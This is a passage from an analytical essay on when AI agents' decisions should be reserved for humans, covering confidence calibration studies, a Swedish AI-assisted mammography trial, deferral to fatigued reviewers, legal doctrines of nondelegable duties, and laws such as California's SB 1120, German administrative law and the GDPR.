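The insurer's threshold for denials was 0.99 with a perfect doctor and 0.97 with a realistic one. Such thresholds are useful only if an agent that reports that much confidence is right about that often. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six companies' flagship models on 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, which the models searched with software tools. When the folder held only the relevant files, GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in every answer. Its confidence averaged 98%, but it was right 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Its answers with at least 90% confidence averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time, although accuracy at that confidence level fell to 89% when the folder also held irrelevant files.

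Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because they used a different date format or abbreviation, so the true gaps are probably smaller. The study still shows that "over 90%" can mean quite different things coming from two leading models. It also matters for whether a second AI system could check the first as cheaply as a doctor could, because the six models tended to fail on the same questions under both the original grading and a provisional correction. The correlation was weaker after the correction, but any such overlap makes a second system less useful as a check than the earlier calculation assumed.

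Forecasting gives worse results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on real events. A Claude model was right on 70% of the 20 forecasts it made with at least 90% confidence, and another model was right on only 34% of 104 such forecasts.

Rare cases pose a problem that better confidence scores can't fully solve. A model that is right on a share p of cases can answer at most p / t of them with accuracy t, even if its confidence scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 5% of the time can answer at most 10% of cases with 50% accuracy. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested small language models on very rare diseases, where they were right at most 5% of the time. On the tenth of cases where each model was most confident, it was right 2% to 18% of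 the time. Systems that first looked up candidate diseases, and used the lookup score as their confidence, were right on 74% to 83% of their most confident tenth. For patients with rare diseases, an insurer may therefore gain more from a different source of confidence than from a higher threshold.

### Proving that errors are rare

Suppose the insurer will let the agent issue denials alone only if it errs in at most 1 in 10,000 cases. By the earlier formula for a test without mistakes, the insurer needs about 30,000 independent cases with no errors to be 95% confident of that. A single error raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases, and two errors raise it to about 63,000. Even an agent with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted level, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error.

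The cases must also be ones the agent would decide alone. If the insurer lets the agent decide only above some confidence level, and a tenth of denials reach that level, the insurer needs about 300,000 denials to get 30,000 usable cases. For a decision that arises 100 times a year, collecting even 30,000 cases would take 300 years.

Testing the agent also requires knowing the right answers. Having one doctor review each case at $20 would cost $600,000, and if the doctor errs in 2% of cases, even a flawless agent would appear to make about 600 mistakes. The insurer could have a panel re-examine every disagreement between doctor and agent, but this would miss cases where both made the same mistake. Showing that an agent errs once in 10,000 denials therefore requires a standard of correctness much better than ordinary medical review. The benchmarks described above, which have 41 or 200 questions,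 can expose bad calibration but can't establish reliability anywhere near this level.

Even 30,000 correct decisions are evidence only about similar cases. *SCOPE* (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better, using a confidence threshold meant to keep errors to 10%. A threshold set on easy cases allowed up to 20% errors on harder ones, and a threshold set on harder cases was needlessly strict on easy ones. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), applying a threshold from one set of factual questions to another prevented the system from answering any questions. Both papers recommend choosing a new threshold using examples from the new setting. Training for better calibration also helps, but *CALIBER* (2026) found that the trained models' confidence still differed from their accuracy on unfamiliar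 kinds of question.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest field evidence comes from a randomized trial in which AI decided how much human attention each case received. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

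The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, though it didn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms among healthy women.

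Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. Mammograms with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10, roughly a tenth of the total, went to two. The radiologists saw the score, and on higher-risk mammograms the software also marked suspicious areas. In that analysis, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group.

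Radiologists made every decision to clear or recall a woman. The software still had considerable influence, because radiologists had instructions to recall anyone in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial therefore used a threshold to set the amount of human reading but reserved the decision for radiologists. It shows that this combination can work at scale, but not how the software would have done on its own or how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms rather than marking suspicious areas. The score estimated cancer risk rather than the software's chance of being right, though a very low score amounts to high confidence that a mammogram is normal.

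Removing the last human reader would have been a much bigger step. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the same held in the trial, software that cleared every mammogram scored 1 to 9 would have missed 10% to 13% of the cancers that screening normally finds.

A Spanish trial of 31,301 women tested a version of that step with a narrower low-risk group. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, software classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a human reader, and radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this strategy found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women. Radiologists also read the mammograms in the usual way, so the trial compared the two strategies without making patients depend on the software.

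The insurer lets its agent approve care but reserves denials for humans, because a wrongful denial is the more harmful mistake. By contrast, the Spanish strategy let software clear women on its own, although the more harmful mistake in screening is usually to clear a woman who has cancer. The argument for automating this decision is that cancer is rare among low-risk mammograms. That argument rests on measured error rates, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks that only a doctor may tell a patient she is healthy.

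### Tired reviewers and busy ones

Even an agent that estimates its own accuracy correctly can defer badly if its estimate of the reviewer's accuracy is wrong. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly identified 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In the insurer's formula, if a doctor's error rate rose from 2% to 6% during a shift, the threshold for issuing a denial would fall from 0.97 to 0.93.

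Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that tracks changes in an expert's accuracy, using the time of day or the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. On chest X-rays, the probability that the combined system ranked an image with a given finding above one without it rose from 79% to about 84%. The radiologist was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the effect of fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. The evidence was better for a simpler task, sorting small photographs, because the researchers replayed three people's real answers in order. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could have been chance.

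The system learns about the expert only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it gets no sign that the doctor has recovered, so it may need to send a few cases to check. A reservation rule avoids this problem because the doctor sees every denial, but it also sends denials to a doctor who is too tired to judge them well. To prevent that, the insurer would have to change the doctor's hours or workload.

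Reviewers also have limited time. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and can answer one question at a time. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. The best time to ask depends on more than the agent's uncertainty. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the person can answer while the agent continues. Because each answer delays the others, no rule that ranks the questions by considering each agent separately is always optimal.

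Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so the results reflect the effect of waiting but not the risk of a bad answer.

For the insurer, then, the $20 cost of a referral isn't fixed. Suppose its doctors can review 100 requests a day and the reservation rule sends them 90 denials. That leaves time for ten of the approvals that the agent is unsure about. If there are more than ten, each additional referral displaces another or delays a patient's care, so its real cost is more than $20. The agent's threshold for approvals should then fall, and the insurer will pay for some scans that a doctor with more time would have questioned.

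## What the law means by a duty or power that cannot be delegated

So far, the case for having a human decide has depended mostly on how often the agent and the doctor are wrong. The law, by contrast, treats some duties and powers as nondelegable, usually no matter how capable the delegate is. Anyone who wants to reserve decisions for humans regardless of model confidence needs a rule like that, but lawyers use "nondelegable" for several different rules, and only some of them require a person to decide anything.

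| Area of law | What the holder may hand over | What the holder must keep | What the rule would ask of an AI agent's user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort | The work | Liability if the work is careless | Answer for the harm |
| Public powers and arbitration | Research and other assistance | The decision | Decide, or get permission to delegate |
| Legislatures and company boards | Detail and analysis | Basic policy and certain major decisions | Set the policy and make the listed decisions |
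| Personal acts | Most formalities | The choice itself | Choose in person |

### Handing over the work but not the liability

In July 2000, a ten-year-old girl got into difficulty during a school swimming lesson in Basildon, England, and suffered a serious brain injury. The swimming teacher and lifeguard worked for an independent contractor, not for the education authority responsible for the school. English law makes employers liable for their employees' negligence, but not normally for a contractor's. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the authority could be liable anyway.

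They held that it could. Some duties require their holder to ensure that whoever does the work takes care. The authority was free to hire a contractor, but if the contractor was negligent, the authority was in breach of its own duty. (The ruling allowed the claim to go ahead. It did not settle whether anyone had been negligent.)

Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, listed five features of such cases:

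1. The injured person is especially vulnerable or dependent, like a patient, child or prisoner.
2. An existing relationship puts that person in the defendant's custody or care and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect them.
3. The person has no control over how the defendant performs the duty.
4. The defendant has delegated an integral part of the duty to a third party, along with the care and control that go with it.
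5. The third party was negligent in that very task, and not in something incidental to it.

Delegating to someone competent does not release a person from a non-delegable duty. Lord Sumption quotes a 1938 judgment in a mining case that held an employer responsible for unsafe work "no matter how competent the agent" it had chosen. According to the same judgment, an owner without technical qualifications must leave technical management to someone else. So the law can require people to delegate work to someone better qualified and still hold them liable for the result.

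The rule exists to protect people who depend on others and can't check the arrangements made for them. Parents have to send their children to school, and they generally know nothing about its contractors. Lady Hale, who agreed with Lord Sumption, added that large organizations may now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. An AI agent is an extreme case because it has no money.

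A hospital that let an agent adjust patients' drug doses would come close to fitting Lord Sumption's description. Its patients are vulnerable, in its care, and unable to control its methods. The last two features in his description fit less well, because they require a third party that can be negligent, and software isn't a legal person. If an outside company ran the agent, that company might be the third party. If the hospital ran it, a court might not need the doctrine of non-delegable duty to hold the hospital liable. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) argues that when an organization chooses a system, configures it and builds it into its work, the system's outputs are part of the organization's own conduct.

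The article, by a personal injury lawyer, draws on litigation over Colossus, a program that insurers adopted around 2000 to value injury claims. Insurers called the program advisory, but it often put substantial pressure on the staff who settled claims. The article then describes a hypothetical health insurer whose AI tool flags claims for extra scrutiny. Staff are officially supposed to review each flagged claim independently, but they have heavy caseloads, and they delay or deny flagged claims unless they write down a reason to ignore the tool. The article argues that if a patient's health gets worse during the delay, nominal human review does not relieve the insurer of responsibility for foreseeable harm.

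The patient who wants a spinal scan would probably gain little from *Woodland*. Someone who asks an insurer to pay for care is not in the insurer's custody, and Lord Sumption warned that a risky activity is not enough to create a nondelegable duty. The patient would have to rely on the insurance contract, ordinary negligence law, or a statute.

*Woodland* also does not guarantee compensation for every mistake, because it requires only careful work. If an accurate agent wrongly denies 100 of 100,000 requests, a court might find that the insurer took every reasonable precaution. Those patients might still be able to claim the benefits their contracts promise, but they might get nothing for the injury caused by the delay.

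*Woodland* is therefore an argument for human answerability. It gives no reason to stop an agent from deciding.

### Powers that the holder must exercise

When a statute gives a power to a particular official or body, administrative law normally forbids the holder to pass it on. The Latin maxim is *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate". Whoever conferred the power chose who would hold it, and the holder has no right to change that choice. The rule is a default, because whoever conferred the power can permit delegation, expressly or by implication.

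In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of an English factory objected that an official, not the minister, had decided to requisition it during the war. The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision counted as the minister's. It reasoned that government could not function if ministers had to make every decision that statutes assign to them personally, and that ministers answer to Parliament for what their officials do. Ministers also answer to Parliament if they choose an official too junior for the task, so the court left questions of competence largely to Parliament.

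Some powers are too serious for this exception. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order. The court held that Parliament had meant the Secretary of State to consider each order personally. It relied on the wording of the legislation and the gravity of detaining someone without trial, not on any doubt about the junior minister's competence.

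The workload argument in *Carltona* applies easily to AI agents, which can handle more cases than any minister. The accountability argument is harder to extend because an official belongs to a department that the minister directs, and it is unclear whether a court would treat software as part of that department. An agency that wants an AI agent to exercise its statutory powers would be safer with a statute that allows it.

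### The arbitrator's invented authorities

Arbitrators hold a similar power, but they get it from the parties to a dispute, who agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling, called an award. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award because the arbitrator had in effect left the decision to AI. According to *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the case, no state court seems to have annulled an award written by AI before.

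Centre de Santé Osman, a care provider, wanted about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period before its first client arrived. The authority refused for the final time in November 2021. Under their agreement, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to file a written notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ didn't file one until August 2024. The two sides took the dispute to Michel Jeanniot, an arbitrator from an agreed list of ten. In August 2025, after a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

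His award cited three court decisions and an arbitration award that did not exist, and a scholarly article that could not be found. The reference numbers he gave for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The number he gave for the arbitration award was similar to that of a real employment case, but that case concerned a 30-day limit in a statute, and he had cited the award as an example of a limit in a contract. These were the only authorities he cited for his own reasoning. The others appeared where he summarized the parties' arguments.

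The Quebec Superior Court inferred from the false citations, on the balance of probabilities, that he had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". No expert had testified that he used AI.

Justice Sheehan gave four reasons why an arbitrator may not do this. Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and experience, and they are entitled to that person's decision. Writing out the reasons for a decision often reveals that a first impression was wrong. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. Finally, arbitration depends on public confidence.

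Only some of these reasons would be as strong if the AI were accurate. The parties would still have a right to the arbitrator they chose. The argument about writing reasons is mostly about avoiding mistakes, so it would weaken. An arbitrator could address at least part of the concern about secrecy by using a private system. Public confidence depends on what people think of AI, which may change.

The judgment does not ban AI assistance. Arbitrators may use researchers, clerks and help with translation or citations, as long as they remain responsible for the reasoning. Justice Sheehan found nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. He distinguished earlier cases about Chinook, a program that displays applicants' files to Canadian immigration officials, because in those cases the officials had made the decisions. The law firm Gowling WLG draws the line where someone or something else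 takes over the reasoning and writing. An award might survive if AI played a minor part in it, or if the false citations concerned a side issue.

The arbitrator may have reached a defensible result. Justice Sheehan rejected a separate argument that enforcing the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, and noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement. He still set aside the award, but accuracy was relevant because he had to consider how much the breach had affected it. He concluded that the effect was probably significant, since checking the citations might have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

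An AI-written award with sound reasoning and real citations would be a harder case. The judgment quotes guidance that forbids Canadian judges to delegate decisions to an assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". That guidance reserves decisions for humans, but it is written for judges, and this case does not show that a court would annul a faultless award solely because the arbitrator delegated the decision to AI.

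Such a case might never reach a court, because a better system would not have produced the false citations that exposed this arbitrator. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* treats the arbitrator's case as a basic example of unlawful sub-delegation. It suggests that signs of AI use may justify making a decision-maker explain how they used it, including the prompts they entered. But if courts can detect delegation only through the machine's mistakes, they will find the rule harder to enforce as systems improve.

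### When nobody has made up their mind

The absence of a human decision helped the losing side in Quebec, but in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) it hurt a man who thought he had won.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter stating that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 and that this figure included interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich relied on it, borrowed money from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later maintained that it had not yet decided whether to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part.

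All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them nevertheless ruled for the tax office because, in their view, a decision generally requires both a conclusion that someone has reached and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest.

As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, the majority took this test from an earlier immigration case, where a tribunal member had plainly made up his mind and the dispute was about when his decision became final. Justice Kerr, dissenting in *Pintarich*, thought the test did not apply there. He noted that Australian agencies already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and that one statute on business names explicitly treated a computer's decision as the agency's own. He would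 have asked whether the action was part of the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Under the majority's test, an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what its staff had been thinking.

The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such situations to be rare. Justice Kerr doubted they would be, given how much human and automated decision-making now depend on each other. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). The Tax Institute's commentator thought the debate over what counts as a decision was of little practical help in running a modern tax system.

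The software in *Pintarich* only filled in a template. An AI agent would make the problem much bigger, because it can handle a request from start to finish without any official thinking about it. If a public insurer's AI agent approved a scan, there might be no approval for the patient to rely on under the majority's test. The patient could argue that the approval letter formed a contract or was a promise the insurer could not go back on. Mr Pintarich raised both arguments too late for the court to consider them.

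So a rule that reserves decisions for humans may harm the people it is meant to protect, unless another rule binds the organization to what its systems send out. The insurer's reservation rule avoids this problem by covering only denials. If it also covered approvals, the insurer might not have to honor those its agent issued by mistake.

### Deciding the policy and delegating the rest

Constitutional limits on delegation depend less on individual cases than on how much power is transferred. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but federal agencies write many of the detailed rules. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), a case about tariffs, the Supreme Court allowed such delegation as long as Congress gives the delegate an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement exists because elected legislators should make the basic policy choices. Congress may want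 to delegate because an agency has expertise, but it must still provide a principle.

The test is lenient. The Court has struck down statutes for failing it only in 1935, and it has accepted standards as vague as "the public interest". The newer major questions doctrine is stricter. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Court treated the environmental agency's lack of expertise in running the electricity system as a sign that Congress had not meant to give it the power, but expertise would not have replaced the missing authorization.

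Applied to an AI agent, these doctrines would govern its instructions more than its individual decisions. The insurer would have to write the coverage rules itself, because an agent told to approve "appropriate" care would largely be setting the policy. An agent with general authority to manage requests should not assume it may stop covering spinal scans altogether. It should ask first, even if confident the change would be an improvement. Neither doctrine would stop the agent from denying a request under rules people wrote.

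The Supreme Court has also accepted very light human approval. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a private company prepared the financial projections behind a charge on telecommunications firms, and the projections took effect if the Federal Communications Commission did nothing for 14 days. The Court held that the Commission was still in charge. An insurer's doctor who let denials take effect by staying silent would at most be ratifying them.

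Company law has a clearer list of reserved decisions. Delaware's corporation statute, which governs many large US companies, requires directors to be natural persons. If a merger needs a shareholder vote, the full board must approve it first and can't delegate that approval to a committee. Directors may rely in good faith on experts the company has chosen with reasonable care. An adviser's competence therefore affects whether directors may rely on the advice, but it doesn't allow the adviser to vote for them.

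A formal vote by the people authorized to decide may not be enough if they have not informed themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without having read the agreement.

Under the business judgment rule, courts normally do not second-guess directors' decisions. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, trace this deference to an assumption that directors, even when they are wrong, are the main authors of their decisions. They accept that directors can use AI for analysis, since directors have never had to do all of it themselves, but argue that deference is defensible only if the AI informs the directors' judgment and does not replace it. If courts adopted this view, a board that merely signed off on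 an AI's recommendation would lose some of its protection from lawsuits, though its decision would still be valid in many cases.

### Choices that only one person can make

Some decisions can be made only by the person they concern. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets others make many decisions for adults who lack the capacity to make them, but not decisions such as voting or consenting to marriage or sex. No relative, official or judge may make these on the person's behalf, however well they know that person. If the person can't make the decision, nobody can, so an adult who can't consent to marriage can't marry.

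Formalities are easier to delegate because, in principle, the person concerned has already made the choice and the delegate only carries it out. British voters can appoint a proxy to cast their vote. Montana allows some couples to marry with stand-ins for both partners. In England, someone else may sign a will if the person making it is present and directs them to.

English law generally does not let people delegate the choice of who will inherit from them. In *Chichester Diocesan Fund v Simpson* (1944), the House of Lords struck down a gift to "charitable or benevolent" causes chosen by the executors, although executors may choose among charities. Yet under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a court can make a will for an adult who lacks capacity. Otherwise, the standard rules of inheritance would always apply to people who had never been able to make a will.

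An AI agent could explain a ballot, fill in a marriage application or draft a will without breaking any of these rules. But it could not make the choice for the person, because the person's own choice determines what is correct. An agent might predict someone's vote correctly 99.9% of the time, but no level of accuracy would make its prediction a vote, and the voter could still choose differently on the day.

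The rule in medicine is more complicated, because consent involves a doctor as well as a patient. Megan Shinal had a recurring brain tumor, and her surgeon, Steven Toms, could try to remove all of it or only part. Removing all of it was riskier but made the tumor less likely to grow back. Shinal discussed the operation with Toms and later asked his physician assistant more questions. During the operation, an artery ruptured, leaving her with brain damage and partial blindness. She sued, arguing that Toms had not properly explained the alternatives. The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider what the assistant had told her, and they found for Toms.

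In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court voted four to three to order a new trial. It held that a doctor must personally give the patient the necessary information, because without a direct conversation the doctor can't be confident that the patient understands. The dissenting judges would have let the doctor rely on qualified staff. In effect, the court was deciding whether "nondelegable" means that the doctor must hold the conversation or only that the doctor is responsible for it.

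Under *Shinal*, a surgeon could not have relied on an AI agent's explanation of an operation, even if the agent explained operations better than any surgeon. But the reason for the rule depends partly on competence. If an agent could reliably test a patient's understanding and pass the results to the surgeon, the argument for a direct conversation would be weaker. Pennsylvania's legislature relaxed the rule in 2021 by letting doctors delegate the explanation to certain other qualified practitioners. Patients kept the right to choose, which does not depend on anyone's competence.

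### Delegates who can be sued, dismissed or voted out

Judges and legislators developed these rules for human delegates, and an AI agent differs from them in ways that affect the analogy.

A school that has to pay for its contractor's negligence can try to recover the money from the contractor. The risk of paying, or of losing the contract, gives the contractor a reason to be careful. An AI agent has no assets or contract to lose, though its user may be able to recover from the company that supplied it, depending on their agreement. The case for leaving liability with the user is therefore even stronger than with a contractor, because the user's own losses may be the main incentive to prevent harm.

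Dismissal removes a bad decision-maker, and the threat of it gives others a reason to decide carefully. An operator can remove a faulty AI agent by shutting it down or retraining it, perhaps more easily than a government can dismiss a civil servant. But it is doubtful that the threat would deter an agent. Deterrence matters less if the agent's mistakes have nothing to do with laziness or self-interest, but then the operator needs some other way to find them.

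It is also debatable whether an AI agent is a delegate, since a judge who uses a calculator hasn't delegated anything. If an agent is only a tool, the maxim against delegation may not apply, but the person who holds the power can still fail to exercise it. In Quebec, the court found both that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and that he had failed to review the result. The second finding would have been enough to condemn his conduct, whatever the software's legal status. A rule for AI agents should therefore depend on whether the right person decided, which courts can determine without settling whether an agent is a delegate.

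The law's prohibitions on delegation apply to AI more readily than its permissions do. The prohibitions mostly rest on facts about the holder, such as that the parties chose this arbitrator or the voters elected this legislature, and those facts are the same whether the delegate is a clerk or a machine. The permissions often rest on facts about the delegate. *Carltona* lets officials act for a minister partly because they work within a department for which the minister answers. Anyone who argues that AI agents may do whatever junior officials may do has to show that something equivalent holds for agents, such as a named person who supervises the system and has the power to stop it.

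None of these doctrines clearly requires the insurer to have a doctor decide whether to deny coverage. The patient did not choose the insurer's doctor as an arbitrator, deciding who pays for a scan is not a personal act like voting, and tort law determines only who is liable. If a doctor must make the decision, that obligation has to come from a statute, a regulator or the insurance contract.

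## Decisions that laws and policies already keep from machines

California's SB 1120 requires a clinician to decide whether to deny a spinal scan on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on those grounds, however confident or accurate it is. Other laws reserve decisions for humans when they involve discretion or when they seriously affect someone, and some reserve whole subjects, such as judging and nuclear launch.

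### Reserving only the refusal

SB 1120 requires a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical questions involved, to decide medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. This comes close to deciding in the broad sense, and merely signing the agent's draft would not satisfy the law.

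California's SB 1120 took effect on January 1, 2025. It covers health plans, disability insurers, specialized health insurers and their contractors, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* says the law appears to apply whether the insurer reviews care before, during or after treatment. Reed Smith (2024) warns of civil and criminal penalties. It also says the law goes further than federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, which lets insurers use AI to assist as long as human professionals are involved in judging medical necessity.

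Before SB 1120, California law already allowed only a competent licensed clinician to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity, so clerks could not make that decision. SB 1120 also bars software from making it.

The law is less clear about approvals. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) summarizes the law as a ban on AI replacing providers' decisions or denying care. But DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) lists a broader requirement that only a clinician may make a medical necessity determination. If approving a scan counts as determining that it is necessary, the insurer's agent could not approve one alone in California. The narrower reading seems more likely because the requirement refers back to the older rule about denials and modifications. The insurers that promised to limit AI to approvals also assumed that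 AI may approve care.

The EU has a similar rule for people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive (2024), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". Software may still assign jobs and calculate pay. Workers can ask a contact person to explain automated decisions, and if they request a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, workers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform.

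Both rules reserve adverse decisions for humans because the people affected rarely object to favorable ones. Insurers also have the motive and the means to correct mistaken approvals, because they pay for them, but a patient may never appeal a mistaken denial. Insurers approve most requests, so reserving denials for humans preserves most of the savings from automation.

Insurers' incentives are another reason to require doctors to review denials. An insurer saves money when it denies care, at least in the short run, and software makes denials almost free. A mandatory review that costs $20 makes each denial more expensive and limits how many the insurer can issue. This restrains an insurer with bad motives even if its doctors are no more accurate than its agent. An accurate agent would remove the concern only if regulators could check its accuracy independently.

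This division works less well when either outcome can harm someone. Suppose a passenger reports that a driver assaulted them. Leaving the driver's account open benefits the driver but may endanger the next passenger. The directive makes the platform wait for a human before suspending the driver, but it doesn't reserve the decision to dismiss the complaint for a human.

Refusals can also be partial. An agent might approve six sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor asked for twelve, or leave a request pending until the patient gives up. California's legislators covered these cases with the words "modify" and "delay", and the EU's legislators used "restrict" and "equivalent detriment".

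*SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, grants that AI can make decisions with accuracy that "vastly exceeds human capabilities", so California's legislators did not assume that doctors are more accurate. It argues for human oversight because training data may be biased and the resulting inferences are often inscrutable. Bias is a kind of error, so an insurer that proved its agent equally reliable for every group of patients would have answered the concern about bias. The statute makes no exception for such an insurer, even though part of the case for the rule depends on the quality of the systems.

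### Reserving discretion

German administrative law restricts automation according to the type of judgment a decision requires, regardless of who benefits. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reprinted in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, has been in force since 2017 and applies to administrative acts, which are binding official decisions in individual cases, such as granting a permit or closing a restaurant. An authority may issue such an act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and there is "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor a margin of assessment).

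An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, such as whether to close or only fine a restaurant that has broken a hygiene rule. It has a margin of assessment when it has some latitude in judging whether a legal condition is met. Examiners have this latitude when grading answers, because a court will check whether they followed the rules but won't normally replace their grade with its own.

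Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report that the conditions have been read as confining automation to cases that computers can manage easily and courts can review in full. The reason based on computers' abilities is weaker now, since AI systems can weigh competing considerations in ways that the software of 2017 could not. The reason based on court review holds up better, because several answers may be lawful where the law leaves a choice, and no score can show that a system chose the right one. An agent could learn to predict what officials usually choose, but the law requires the official to consider the case at hand.

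The other condition is also a major limit, because even a purely mechanical decision can be automated only if a legal provision already allows it for that kind of decision. For example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters issue license fee notices automatically if no discretion or margin of assessment is involved. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find that German authorities have barely used fully automated systems so far, partly because the law is restrictive.

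The rules for taxes and social benefits are looser. A German tax office may assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing an explanation in a designated field of the return. Risk software also selects returns for officials to examine, and the tax code requires them to examine a random sample. This is a form of deferral, but the taxpayer or random selection can trigger it as well as the software. The random sample also solves a problem that arose with tired reviewers, because it produces evidence about cases that the system would otherwise have decided alone.

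A similar safeguard applies in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. A text from the state parliament, the Landtag, combines the section 35a test with a duty to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated process would miss.

Section 35a restricts only full automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that German law places few limits on software that recommends decisions, but they warn that officials may accept the recommendations uncritically and stop exercising the discretion the law gave them. Officials who do this merely approve the software's choices, which section 35a was supposed to prevent.

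Austria's written rules go further than Germany's. According to a text from the Austrian Parliament, a human must approve every decision an authority issues under the general procedure act, including those that leave no room for judgment. In Germany, where a statute provides for it, a permit counts as granted if the authority misses its deadline, even though nobody has decided anything. Germany's federal government described draft wording on such deemed approvals in a June 2026 progress report (Bundesregierung, 2026). The wording is for a bill to amend the Administrative Procedure Act, and the government hoped to bring the bill to the cabinet by the end of the year.

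### Reserving decisions with serious effects

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. In the SCHUFA case, the court extended the prohibition to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

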